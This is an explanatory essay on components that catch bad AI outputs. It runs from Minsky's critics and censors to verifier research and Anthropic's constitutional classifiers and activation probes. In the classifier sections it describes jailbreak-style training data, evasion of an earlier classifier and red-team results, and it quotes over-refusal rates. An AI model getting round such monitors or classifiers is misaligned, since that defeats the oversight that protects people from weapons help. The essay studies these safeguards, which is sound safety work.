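# Negative expertise in AI: components whose job is to catch bad outputs

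## What Minsky meant by negative expertise

Negative expertise is knowledge of what not to do. The term comes from Marvin Minsky, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and one of the founders of research on artificial intelligence (AI). Minsky proposed that a mind contains many small components, which he called critics, that only recognise mistakes and stop them. AI systems now contain critics too. Some block harmful text before anybody reads it. Others describe the faults in an answer, score the steps of a proof, or look for signs that a system is stating something it represents as false. Minsky wrote mostly about people and had no experiments to report, but before most of this software existed, he worked out when a critic can act and the drawbacks of each choice.

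In *Negative Expertise*, Minsky (1994) criticized the expert systems of the time, which stored a specialist's knowledge as rules of the form "if X happens, do Y". Such rules miss much of what makes a person competent, which includes knowing what not to do. Someone on a cliff path needs a way home and also a rule against walking towards the edge. A person who never made mistakes would pass for an expert.

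Minsky borrowed an argument from biology to explain why negative expertise should be plentiful. Most mutations harm an animal because its ancestors all survived long enough to breed, so it is already near a local peak of fitness, where most changes make it worse. He thought ideas might be similar. Once people could reason, they could also fall for fallacies, and longer plans brought more intricate mistakes. In his account, people manage by finding "islands of consistency" where commonsense reasoning seems safe and by marking their boundaries.

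All of this is hard to test. Psychologists can record what a person does, but when a bad idea fails to occur, they have nothing to record. Introspection doesn't help either, because the processes are unconscious. Knowledge engineers, who interviewed specialists to write their skill down as rules, had the same problem because experts cannot describe inhibitions they never notice. Other people can sometimes see signs of these inhibitions, such as subjects a person avoids or a habit of citing only favourable examples.

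The same feature makes the theory hard to refute. In *Jokes and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious*, Minsky (1980) had already guessed that a person might accumulate millions of prohibitions, and that these might make up a large portion of what the person knows. No measurement supports either guess. Some of his applications of the theory are also ingenious but not very convincing. He suggested that the moment of decision may be only the moment when the comparison of alternatives stops, and that the experience of beauty may owe a good deal to critics that have become inactive.

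Minsky's remarks on creativity are more useful to anyone building a machine. It is easy to write a program that produces novelties. For Minsky, a creative problem-solver is distinguished by how few failed attempts come before a success. Early AI programs searched for solutions by growing a tree of possibilities and then pruning the bad branches. It would take less work never to grow those branches, just as a person who decides to leave a room does not consider the window and reject it. So it matters a lot how early negative knowledge is applied.

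### Corrector, suppressor, censor

The 1980 memo distinguished stopping an idea already in the mind from keeping it from arising. Minsky's 1986 book, *The Society of Mind*, gave the agents that do these two jobs separate names in its section on *Suppressors*. *From Pain to Suffering* (Minsky, 2005), a draft chapter of a later book, added the corrector and illustrated all three agents with the same example, a hand and a flame.

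A corrector acts when a hand is already moving toward something hot. It detects the danger and stops the movement, but it may act too late to prevent a burn.

A suppressor acts while the person is still considering the movement. It recognises the state of mind that came before the earlier burn and vetoes the action. This is safer but slower, since the person can't act until they think of something else to do. A classifier that blocks a harmful answer before the user reads it also acts at this point.

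A censor acts even earlier, on the states of mind that usually lead to the thought of touching the flame. It turns the person's thinking in another direction before the idea comes up, so the person loses no time and notices nothing. Minsky suggested that some experts are so quick partly because the wrong moves do not occur to them.

Minsky argued that a censor can block a thought before it occurs if it recognises the thought's precursors, the states that tend to come just before it. This was his answer to an apparent paradox, much like that of being told not to think of a monkey. The censor learns the precursors using a short-term memory, which holds what has just happened, and a long-term memory. When a mistake occurs, the censor stores the state that preceded it in long-term memory. The next time that state occurs, the censor steers towards a different next step, since most states can lead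 to several. If every option from that state turns out to be bad, the censor has to intervene one step earlier.

The section on *Censors* in *The Society of Mind* explains that a censor needs much more memory the earlier it acts, because more routes lead to the unwanted state and the censor must recognise all of them. Suppose that ten different states can lead into any given state. A censor that acts one step before the thought of touching the flame must then store 10 precursors. Two steps before, it must store 100, and six steps before, a million. In general, with b ways into each state, a censor that acts k steps before must store b to the power k precursors. Minsky warned of this exponential growth. He concluded that nobody could solve a complex problem with censors alone, however early they acted, and that one also needs a positive plan.

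### The A-brain and the B-brain

Minsky's design for a machine with negative knowledge has two parts, an A-brain and a B-brain. The A-brain receives inputs from the outside world and can act on it. The B-brain has no contact with the outside world. It receives its inputs from inside the A-brain and sends its outputs back there.

B then has rules about how A thinks. If A keeps returning to the same state, B interrupts it and makes it try another approach. If A is making matters worse, B shuts down the part of A responsible and lets a different part take over. B also switches to a different part if A has asked "why?" more than three times in a row. None of these rules mentions the subject A is working on. Minsky claimed that B could still be useful, just as a management consultant can assess how a client approaches a problem without understanding every detail of the client's profession.

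The claim is plausible for some faults. Looping and aimless wandering leave a pattern in A's activity that looks much the same whether A is playing chess or planning a dinner. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) describes the B-brain as a device for dealing with errors that can occur in any problem-solving method that involves search. But if A makes a factual error, such as concluding in three tidy steps that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat, the form of its reasoning gives B no grounds to intervene. A critic for that mistake needs some information about mushrooms, just as the censor in the earlier example needs some information about flames.

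In later work Minsky extended the two parts to six levels, each of which deals with problems in the levels beneath it.

### Why add a critic instead of repairing the fault

Minsky thought it was often unwise to respond to a mistake by repairing whatever produced it. Once a component works well, others come to depend on it, and changing it may disrupt them. Attempts to improve a program, for example, are likely to introduce new bugs, so new software often contains large blocks of old code that programmers are afraid to change. Deleting the connection that led to the mistake also removes the chance to find out what went wrong and avoid related mistakes.

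Minsky made the argument more generally in the 1980 memo. A general method is valuable because it applies to so many cases, and almost any change that makes it fit one particular failure will make it worse elsewhere. His example is a child who wants a sibling's toy and seizes it, which is the most general way of getting things one wants. The parents stop this, but a child who learned never to take anything it wants would be helpless. The child should keep the old method and add a prohibition for this kind of case. Minsky likewise recommended leaving established parts of a mind alone and adding critics that intervene in the circumstances where those parts have failed, as one attaches exceptions to a rule.

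The price is that the faulty part stays faulty. The mistake comes back whenever the critic does not recognise the circumstance.

Minsky also warned that people can accumulate too many critics. Some experts have learned so many ways for a project to go wrong that they can hardly explore a new idea. A person with every critic switched off would see no flaws and feel elated, while a person with too many switched on would find fault with everything, including their own goals, and get nothing done. Long-range plans suffer most because they begin as rough sketches, which are easy to criticize. He conjectured that ordinary thinking works in a cycle. Most of the critics first switch off so that some options can appear, and then many switch on to examine them. The person picks a promising option and pursues it until a critic detects that progress has stopped. Minsky supposed that people often run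 through this cycle too fast to notice, though his only evidence was a comparison with the mood swings of manic-depressive illness.

### Early programs with critics

Few people have tried to implement much of Minsky's theory, according to Singh, but programs that criticise their own work are older than most of it. Minsky's 1980 memo names Gerald Sussman's doctoral thesis among the first serious studies of bugs. Sussman's program HACKER wrote small programs for stacking toy blocks. *Progress Report* (Sussman, 1973) describes a typical failure, though Sussman had not yet coded the debugging part. The goal is a tower with block A on B and B on C. HACKER puts A on B and protects that result. To lift B, it must then clear B's top by moving A, and the protection raises an error. HACKER traces the error to the order of the steps and swaps them. Starting with an arbitrary order made sense because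 n steps have n! possible orders, far too many to examine, as *Planning and Problem Solving* (Cohen, 1982) points out. Earl Sacerdoti's planner NOAH instead put off choosing an order. *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans* (Sacerdoti, 1975) represents a plan as a set of partially ordered steps. NOAH filled in more detail each round and ran each new version past three critics. The programming blog My Secret Life as a Spaghetti Coder gives Sacerdoti's names for them as Resolve Conflicts, Use Existing Objects and Eliminate Redundant Preconditions. Patrick Winston, also at MIT, adopted Minsky's word "censor" in *Learning by Augmenting Rules and Accumulating Censors* (1982). He used censors to prevent a program from misapplying what it had learned, just as a rule that birds fly needs an exception for ostriches. With expert critiquing systems, a person supplied both the problem and a proposed solution,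 and the program returned a critique. Some of these programs also suggested repairs.

### Terms for present-day systems

Many of today's critics check the output of language models. A *language model* is a program that computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is for a given stretch of text. It writes an answer by repeatedly picking a continuation, adding it to the text and computing again. Its behaviour depends on internal numbers, often billions of them. Developers set these numbers by training, an automatic procedure that works through an enormous body of text and adjusts the numbers little by little to improve the predictions.

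A *generator* is the component that produces an answer, a plan or an action. A *critic* is any component whose job is to recognise faults in a generator's output. These are roles, and one language model can fill either, or both in turn.

One of the difficulties Minsky complained of is that nobody can observe the bad ideas a person never has. In software, an engineer can log every output that a critic stops, and can also give the critic outputs with known faults and count the faults it finds. A *miss* (or false negative) is a bad output that the critic passes, and a *false alarm* (or false positive) is a good output that it flags. In the following invented example, a critic has judged 100 outputs.

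| | Critic flags it | Critic passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad output | 8 | 2 (misses) | 10 |
| Good output | 12 (false alarms) | 78 | 90 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The *base rate* is the share of all outputs that are bad, here 10 in 100, or 10%. *Recall* is the share of bad outputs that the critic flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of the critic's flags that are correct, here 8 of 20, or 40%. A critic can therefore catch most bad outputs even when most of its flags are wrong.

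Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Write r for recall, f for the share of good outputs that the critic wrongly flags, and b for the base rate. Then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

In the table, r is 0.8, f is 12/90 and b is 0.1, which gives the 40% above. Suppose the same critic, with the same r and f, is applied to a system in which only one output in a thousand is bad. Out of 100,000 outputs, 100 are bad, and the critic flags 80 of them along with 13,320 good ones. Precision falls to about 0.6% although the critic has not changed, so a precision figure means little without the base rate.

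Many critics produce a score instead of a yes or no. The *threshold* is the score above which the critic flags an output, and whoever runs the system can adjust it. In the example, lowering the threshold might catch all 10 bad outputs but also flag 30 good ones, which would raise recall to 100% and lower precision to 25%. If the critic flags everything, recall is perfect, precision equals the base rate, and no output gets through.

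This is a numerical version of Minsky's over-critical expert. Adding critics can have the same effect as lowering the threshold if each critic has a veto. If twenty critics each wrongly flag 2% of good outputs, independently of one another, together they would stop about a third of the good outputs (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33).

*Training by reward* uses a critic to change the generator itself, rather than only to flag or block its outputs. The generator produces many outputs, the critic (called a reward model) scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the generator's internal numbers to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. Minsky's B-brain already had a similar rule, that B should reinforce A's learning system when A does something B rates as good. The result is more like a censor than a suppressor, because bad outputs become less likely to arise and no time is spent vetoing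 them. Training by reward also goes against Minsky's 1980 advice, because it alters a general mechanism to remove particular faults.

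## Is it easier to recognise a fault than to produce good work?

A critic is useful only if it can judge work that the generator got wrong. When one language model fills both roles, it has to recognise mistakes it could not avoid. When the critic is a weaker model or a person, it has to recognise the mistakes of a more capable model. Many researchers think this is realistic because they believe verification is easier than generation. The *generation-verification gap* is the difference between how well a model judges outputs and how well it produces them.

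### Three claims under one slogan

When researchers say that it is easier to recognise a fault than to produce good work, they can mean at least three different things, which *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) calls the computational, factual and aesthetic claims.

Sudoku illustrates the computational claim. Checking a finished grid means confirming that each of the 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes contains every digit once and that the printed clues are unchanged. Solving a puzzle with 50 blank cells means finding the right filling among 9⁵⁰ possible ones, a 48-digit number. Good methods skip nearly all of these, but no known method stays fast on every puzzle as the grids get larger.

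Computer scientists express this with two classes of problems. P contains those that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. The blog post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) states the open question of whether every problem that is verifiable in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time. Most researchers believe the answer is no, but nobody has proved it, so Davidson and colleagues go too far when they call generation "provably" harder for many problems. The classes also describe how work grows with problem size, which has no direct bearing on whether a particular language model checks a particular answer well.

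For facts, the claim that checking is easier than producing rests on the difference between recognition and recall, which psychologists have studied for decades. A person may fail to remember a name and still pick it from a list. A language model that checks a fact only has to choose between "true" and "false". To produce the fact, it has to pick the right words, one after another, from its whole vocabulary. Search plays little part here, because a model can work through a sudoku by trying possibilities, but if it never learned who won a match in 1974, more thinking will not supply the name.

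The aesthetic claim is that people can recognise excellent work without being able to match it, as most readers of Shakespeare do. Language models sometimes rate a stronger model's outputs above their own. The aesthetic claim is the hardest of the claims to test because there is no answer key, so researchers can mostly measure only whether judges agree with one another.

### Tasks on both sides

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei lists everyday tasks that are easier to check than to do, including sudoku, crosswords, and questions whose answer takes hundreds of web pages to find but only a quick search to confirm. Other examples in the essay take about as much effort to check as to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers means adding them again, and following somebody else's data-processing code can take as long as writing one's own.

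Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people. Many scientific hypotheses also take much longer to test than to propose.

One of Wei's examples of easy checking is less convincing, because how easy a check is depends on which faults it has to cover. Wei writes that a team of engineers needs years to write the code for a site like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly verify that the site works. But a layperson who can verify that photos load and messages arrive can't tell whether the site leaks passwords or will fail when ten times as many people use it.

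Wei also points out that people can make checking easier by preparing for it. With an answer key, anybody can mark a mathematics competition, and with a good set of tests, a computer can judge a program in seconds. The difficult part is then writing the key or the tests, and an error in them causes a miss or a false alarm every time somebody uses them.

He then proposes a "verifier's law", according to which AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. His evidence is that most benchmarks (standard test sets for AI) are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he notes that a benchmark that was hard to verify would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore contain few tasks that are hard to check, and they can't show how well AI does on such tasks.

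### The dispute over Wentworth's post

This question matters to anyone who hopes to hand work to AI systems and check the results. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), traces much of his disagreement with another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, to this point. His best guess is that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to check, which would make delegation broadly workable. Wentworth thinks many of the properties people care about are hard to check.

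His earlier post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, gives a theoretical objection. People who find it obvious that verification is easier than generation have often spent a lot of time thinking about P and NP. But NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so they have noticed something much weaker, that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check.

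Wentworth's counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop instead of running forever. It is easy to write one, such as a program that prints a word and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can check every program and always determine correctly whether it halts.

The main reply in the comments under the post was that this compares the easiest case of making with the hardest case of checking. If a customer orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall, the supplier can simply make a twelve-inch pile. A customer who receives a pile of 6.0000001 inches would need very precise instruments to check it, but can also just ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who orders a program that halts can send back any program that does not obviously halt.

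CSER, a research centre on existential risk at the University of Cambridge, makes a related point about code in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. No procedure can predict the consequences of every program, but engineers routinely predict some consequences of specific programs and can write code that is easier to verify. Similarly, many websites accept text in a simple formatting language instead of raw web code, which can hide harmful instructions.

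This reply works against the halting example. A critic does not need to judge every possible output if it can recognise enough of the good ones and reject the rest. It will then raise false alarms, rejecting correct work that it can't follow. These do little harm with sand or simple programs, but they do a lot if the only available proof of a theorem, or the only good design for a chip, is one that nobody can follow.

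Wentworth answered that adversaries make checking hard. A check has to work for every input it might receive, and someone who wants to deceive the checker will look for inputs where it fails. Their output will not look doubtful, so nobody will send it back. He also suspected that everyday intuitions about checking come from a biased sample, since people tend to outsource the work that is easiest to check.

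Probably the best argument from the slogan's defenders is that a correct report of a security hole is usually easy to confirm, even when it is extremely hard to tell whether a program has one. People could therefore have AI critics search for holes and check only the critics' reports. Debate, in which two models point out each other's errors to a judge, rests on the same idea. The defenders asked for a counterexample, a hole that is hard to confirm even after somebody has described it. Wentworth's side replied that people would rarely notice such cases, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence. They also cited juries, which hear lawyers expose the flaws in each other's arguments and still reach unreliable verdicts. But juries may be unreliable for many other reasons.

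Another reader objected that programmers could repair every hole an AI critic reports, and have the critic check again each time, without ever establishing what they wanted to show, that the program has no holes.

I find it helps to restate this in terms of the sudoku.

Once somebody has found a fault in a program, others can confirm it quickly, but finding it takes a search that may be as hard as any other kind of generation. Certifying that there is no fault means showing that the whole search would find nothing. Grid puzzles show the same difference, since a finished grid proves that a puzzle has a solution, but nobody knows an equally short proof, for puzzles of every size, that a puzzle has none. The ease of checking a stated fault is therefore a reason to trust a critic's confirmed flags. It gives no comparable reason to trust an output because the critic flagged nothing, a result that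 also depends on how long the critic was able to look.

### Recognising facts before recalling them

The factual claim is easier to test, and Davidson and colleagues did so with invented facts. Nobody outside an AI company knows how often a real fact appeared in a model's training data, and this unknown would confound any comparison that used real facts. The researchers made up 25 facts in each of six subjects, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact. They then trained a smaller and a larger model from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2) on these sentences. During training, they asked each model to name the cure, to judge whether the correct candidate was right, and to do the same for an incorrect one. None of these questions appeared in the training material.

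A fair measure of checking has to allow for guessing. Let α be the share of proposed answers that are incorrect (the base rate), A the share of correct answers that the model accepts, and R the share of incorrect answers that it rejects (its recall). The weighted accuracy is

U = (1 − α)A + αR.

A model that accepts everything scores 1 − α, and one that rejects everything scores α. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the better of these two constant strategies:

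U′ = U − max(α, 1 − α).

Suppose that 10% of proposed answers are incorrect, and that a model accepts 95% of the correct ones and rejects 40% of the incorrect ones. Its accuracy is 0.895, but its U′ is −0.005, which means it does slightly worse than a model that accepts everything. However, U′ treats a miss and a false alarm as equally serious, which they often are not.

In every family, the models learned to verify an invented fact before they could produce it. At some stages they verified well above chance while producing almost no correct answers. The gap usually closed with more training, though it persisted throughout in the smaller Phi-4 model. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

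GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, then flagship models from OpenAI and Google, showed similar patterns on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the correct score half the time. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones, an average of 84%. The difference between 50% and 84% exaggerates the advantage of checking, because guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right and hardly any of the scores. On a scale where guessing is 0 and perfection is 1, GPT 5.4 reached about two thirds for checking scores and one half for producing them. More reasoning effort did not close the gap.

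The researchers rewrote the training sentences to give a new answer, and the models switched to producing it. But when asked to verify the old answer, they still accepted it as well as the new one. The new sentences never stated that the old answer was now false. Real updates often leave this out too, since a report that a company has a new chief executive may not mention the previous one. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a weaker form of the same fault on the weekly American song chart. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the given position in a neighbouring week than at rejecting another song from the top ten.

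In the experiment with changed facts, the models produce the right answer but fail to reject the wrong one, so for them recognising the fault is harder than producing good work. *The Generative AI Paradox*, a 2023 paper by Peter West and colleagues, had already raised this possibility in its subtitle, "What It Can Create, It May Not Understand". The more recent experiment gives a specific example, which is awkward for anyone who uses a model to check whether a document is out of date.

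### Learning to check without learning to solve

The results on facts don't settle whether a model can learn to verify something well without ever learning to produce it. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can, even when the same model is both the critic and the generator.

In this design, called an implicit reward model, the score of an answer y to a question x is

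r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where π₀ is the probability that the model gave the answer before training, π is the probability afterwards, and β is a fixed positive number. An answer scores well if training has made it more probable. One might expect such a critic to struggle wherever solving is harder than checking, because raising the score of a correct answer also means making the model more likely to write it.

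The theorem shows that the increase can be tiny. A model can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one while its total probability of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of no more than e^(δ/β). If that probability started at one in a billion and δ equals β, it can stay below three in a billion, so the generator is still practically useless even though the critic ranks every pair correctly.

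Razin and colleagues proved that such a model exists, but the proof does not guarantee that training will produce one, so they also ran an experiment using Hamiltonian cycles. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every network. The researchers trained a small language model, Pythia-1B, on pairs of routes in which only one was a Hamiltonian cycle. On new networks, the model gave the correct route the higher score in 99.3% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. It produced no correct cycles, even for the networks it had trained on.

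This is good evidence that a model can learn to check answers without learning to solve the problem. But the conditions made checking easier, because the rule for a correct answer is short and exact, and nobody was choosing incorrect routes to fool the model.

### Problem, generator and verifier

Most checking by language models involves messier material. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Most were small models, well behind today's leading systems. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning and then gave a verdict, without seeing the correct answer.

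Problem difficulty mainly affected false alarms and had no consistent effect on recall. The verifiers accepted most correct answers to easy problems but rejected more of them on hard ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest from their case studies that this happens because verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject a correct answer when their own is wrong. In these cases, the verifier is not using any method of checking that might be easier than solving the problem.

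Recall depended much more on which model had made the mistake. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the larger verifiers, caught 68% of the incorrect mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Both figures cover the same problems, because the researchers kept only those on which every generator had made at least one mistake. Weak generators tended to contradict themselves, which made their mistakes easier to detect, while strong ones carried an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument.

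These figures show that a verifier's approval can add little evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose that 10% of answers are wrong and the verifier never raises a false alarm. With a recall of 68%, the share of wrong answers among those it passes falls from 10% to about 3.4%. With a recall of 17%, it falls only to about 8.4%. A stronger generator may make fewer mistakes, but the verifier catches a smaller share of them.

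Verifiers that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking answers, most clearly on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of incorrect ones rejected) soon levelled off at around 0.65 as verifiers got better at solving problems. Guessing would score 0.5. On some hard reasoning problems, the verifiers did worse than guessing. Using a larger verifier therefore does not reliably help on hard problems, where people most want better checking.

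### Confirming a fault that somebody else has found

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports more optimistic figures, from a test based on the idea that a stated fault is easy to confirm. Eight models wrote mathematics questions for one another. The model that wrote a question could accept another model's answer or claim a specific fault in it, such as an invalid step. A panel of other models then ruled on the claim, and people with advanced degrees decided cases where the panel was not unanimous.

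In a follow-up analysis, Marro and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, as the reference. The share of answers it judged correct ranged from 16% to 99% across the eight models. On critiques, it agreed with the models' verdicts between 88% and 96% of the time, depending on the model. GPT-3.5, the weakest, got 15.7% of its answers right, but GPT-5.4 agreed with 95.3% of its verdicts. Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is substantially easier than avoiding them.

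The agreement figures need to be compared with those of a judge who upholds every claim without reading it. According to the published totals, the models claimed a fault in 618 answers. Question authors won 671 contests, 78 of them because the other model gave no answer, so the judges upheld 593 claims, or 96% of the 618. A judge who upheld every claim would have matched the final rulings about 96% of the time. We can't tell from the totals whether the same share holds when GPT-5.4 is the reference. If it does, U′ is below zero for seven of the eight models and barely above it for the eighth, Gemini 3 Pro.

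The F1 scores in the same analysis, which combine precision and recall, nearly match those of a judge that upholds everything. Such a judge has a recall of 1, a precision equal to its agreement rate a, and an F1 of 2a/(1 + a). For GPT-3.5's rate of 0.953, this formula gives the published value of 0.976, and the other seven models' scores are within about 0.001 of what it gives. This doesn't prove that the models upheld everything. In one published example, GPT-3.5 ruled against a claim that the other judges upheld, even though it noted that the defender had conceded the error. But the figures can't show that weak models tell sound critiques from unsound ones, because there were so few unsound critiques to reject.

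They also concern faults that a critic had already stated, so they contain no information about the faults that every critic missed. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that an answer that survives criticism may still be wrong, and they looked for signs of this. Among 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question, GPT-5.4 judged 160 incompatible, meaning at least one answer in each was wrong. The rate was 14.5% or more for pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs among the four strongest models. They take this as a sign that misses become rarer as models improve. That may be right, but two models that make the same mistake give compatible answers, so this test would not detect the error.

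## Classifiers that block harmful material

Many companies that offer a language model to the public also run classifiers that stop it from giving harmful help, such as instructions for making a weapon. Such a classifier checks whether a text falls under rules that people wrote in advance. It doesn't have to check whether an answer is correct, which was hard for the verifiers in the previous section. Much of the difficulty comes from the traffic. The classifier checks every conversation, usually while the user waits, and its precision is low because nearly all conversations are harmless.

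Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published descriptions of two versions of its system, one from 2025 and one from 2026. The system is meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### From written rules to a blocked answer

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of these classifiers. The developers start with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that permit some classes of content and forbid others. The rules permit recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas.

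Claude then writes many example requests and answers for every class. The developers vary these by translating them into other languages and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safety training. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that an early version of the resulting training set held about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about biological weapons and half harmless. Because the examples come from the rules, the developers can change a rule and generate new examples without waiting for real incidents.

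Next, the developers train two language models on the labelled examples, one to score users' requests and the other to score Claude's answers. To reduce false alarms, the training also includes a fixed set of harmless requests from a contractor.

Somebody then has to choose a threshold. In later tests of this design, Anthropic's researchers picked the thresholds at which the system refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This method sets the refusal rate first, and that determines the recall.

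One classifier scores the request, and the other scores the answer as Claude writes it. If either score passes the threshold, the system blocks the request or cuts off the rest of the answer. Stopping an answer partway through resembles what Minsky's corrector does, and it may also come too late.

Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that Claude's own training did not stop. This may somewhat overstate their effectiveness, since the attacks were synthetic, like most of the training examples. The classifiers also increased the computation required by 23.7%. People later found ways to evade this version, and Anthropic revised the design.

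### The 2026 version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, began by having one classifier judge each answer together with its question. A classifier that receives only the answer can't tell whether "Use twice as much and keep it cool" is harmless advice about bread dough or possibly dangerous advice about something else. The new *exchange classifier* scores the question alone, then scores the whole exchange repeatedly as the answer grows. The old request classifier worked well in this role without special training. But the new system used 50% more compute than the previous one, because a larger model now processed the answers.

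To save money, the researchers put a cheaper classifier in front of the exchange classifier, and in the final system that cheaper classifier is a probe. While a language model writes, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, for every word fragment. Normally the computer uses them once and discards them. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

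z = w·a + c,

where a is the list of activations, w the list of weights and c a constant. The larger z is, the more likely the probe considers the exchange to be harmful. Researchers also build probes to look for lying, but this one looks only for harmful content. It resembles Minsky's B-brain in that its inputs come from inside the component it supervises.

Probes add little computation because they reuse what the model has already computed. Cunningham and Wei's team give an example based on Google's Gemma 3 models. A probe on all 46 layers of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per word fragment, while a separate classifier built from the 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

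The probe was harder to train than the formula suggests. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to give a score at every point in an answer. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless remarks about garden fertiliser, and only one of them goes on to something forbidden. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for the shared opening, although the opening is harmless. The researchers changed the training in two ways. They averaged z over the latest 16 word fragments, so that one odd value could not trigger an alarm. They also gave the error at position t the weight

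v(t) = exp(z̄(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z̄(s)/τ),

where z̄ is the averaged score, τ is a constant (they used 1), and the sum runs over all positions s. Where the probe gives a low score, the weight is close to zero, so the probe can rate the fertiliser remarks as harmless at almost no penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, as it should, because one flag is enough to cut off an answer.

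On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attempts to defeat the classifiers, the probe did nearly as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

In the finished system, the probe screens every exchange and sends those above a threshold to the separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

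final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The probe's and the classifier's scores are both log-odds, so zero means that harmful and harmless are equally likely. In an invented example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.25, and a threshold of zero would let the exchange pass. Combining scores helps most when the two components make different mistakes. The scores of the probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and the pair with the probe performed better. The researchers chose the weights in this comparison on the same data they used for scoring, which slightly favours combinations, but equal weights did almost as well.

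### What the cost and refusal figures measure

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, with the cost of the previous generation set to 100.

| System | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined score | 3.5 | 0.050% |

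The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the guarded model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

The summary also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% for the old system to 0.05% for the new one, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals when Anthropic added the old system's classifiers to Claude, about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The increase was not statistically significant. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new system flagged between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers score real traffic without affecting the answers. It includes correct flags as well as false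 alarms.

In the table, which gives a fairer comparison, the previous generation refused 0.073% of traffic and the final system 0.050%, a drop of about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The final system uses far less compute than the previous generation, but its refusal rate fell by much less than 87%.

The evidence that the final system is harder to defeat is also weaker than it looks. Paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the previous generation over about 695,000 attempts, and one in the final system over about 198,000. If the two were equally hard to defeat and the attempts were independent, a result at least this favourable to the final system would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

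### How many of the flags are right

The earlier formula for precision follows from Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a flag given a harmful request into the probability of a harmful request given a flag:

P(harmful | flag) = P(flag | harmful) × P(harmful) / P(flag).

The left side is precision, and the first two terms on the right are recall, r, and the base rate, b. A flag can come from a harmful request or from a harmless one, so if f is again the share of harmless requests flagged,

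P(flag) = rb + f(1 − b),

and therefore

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

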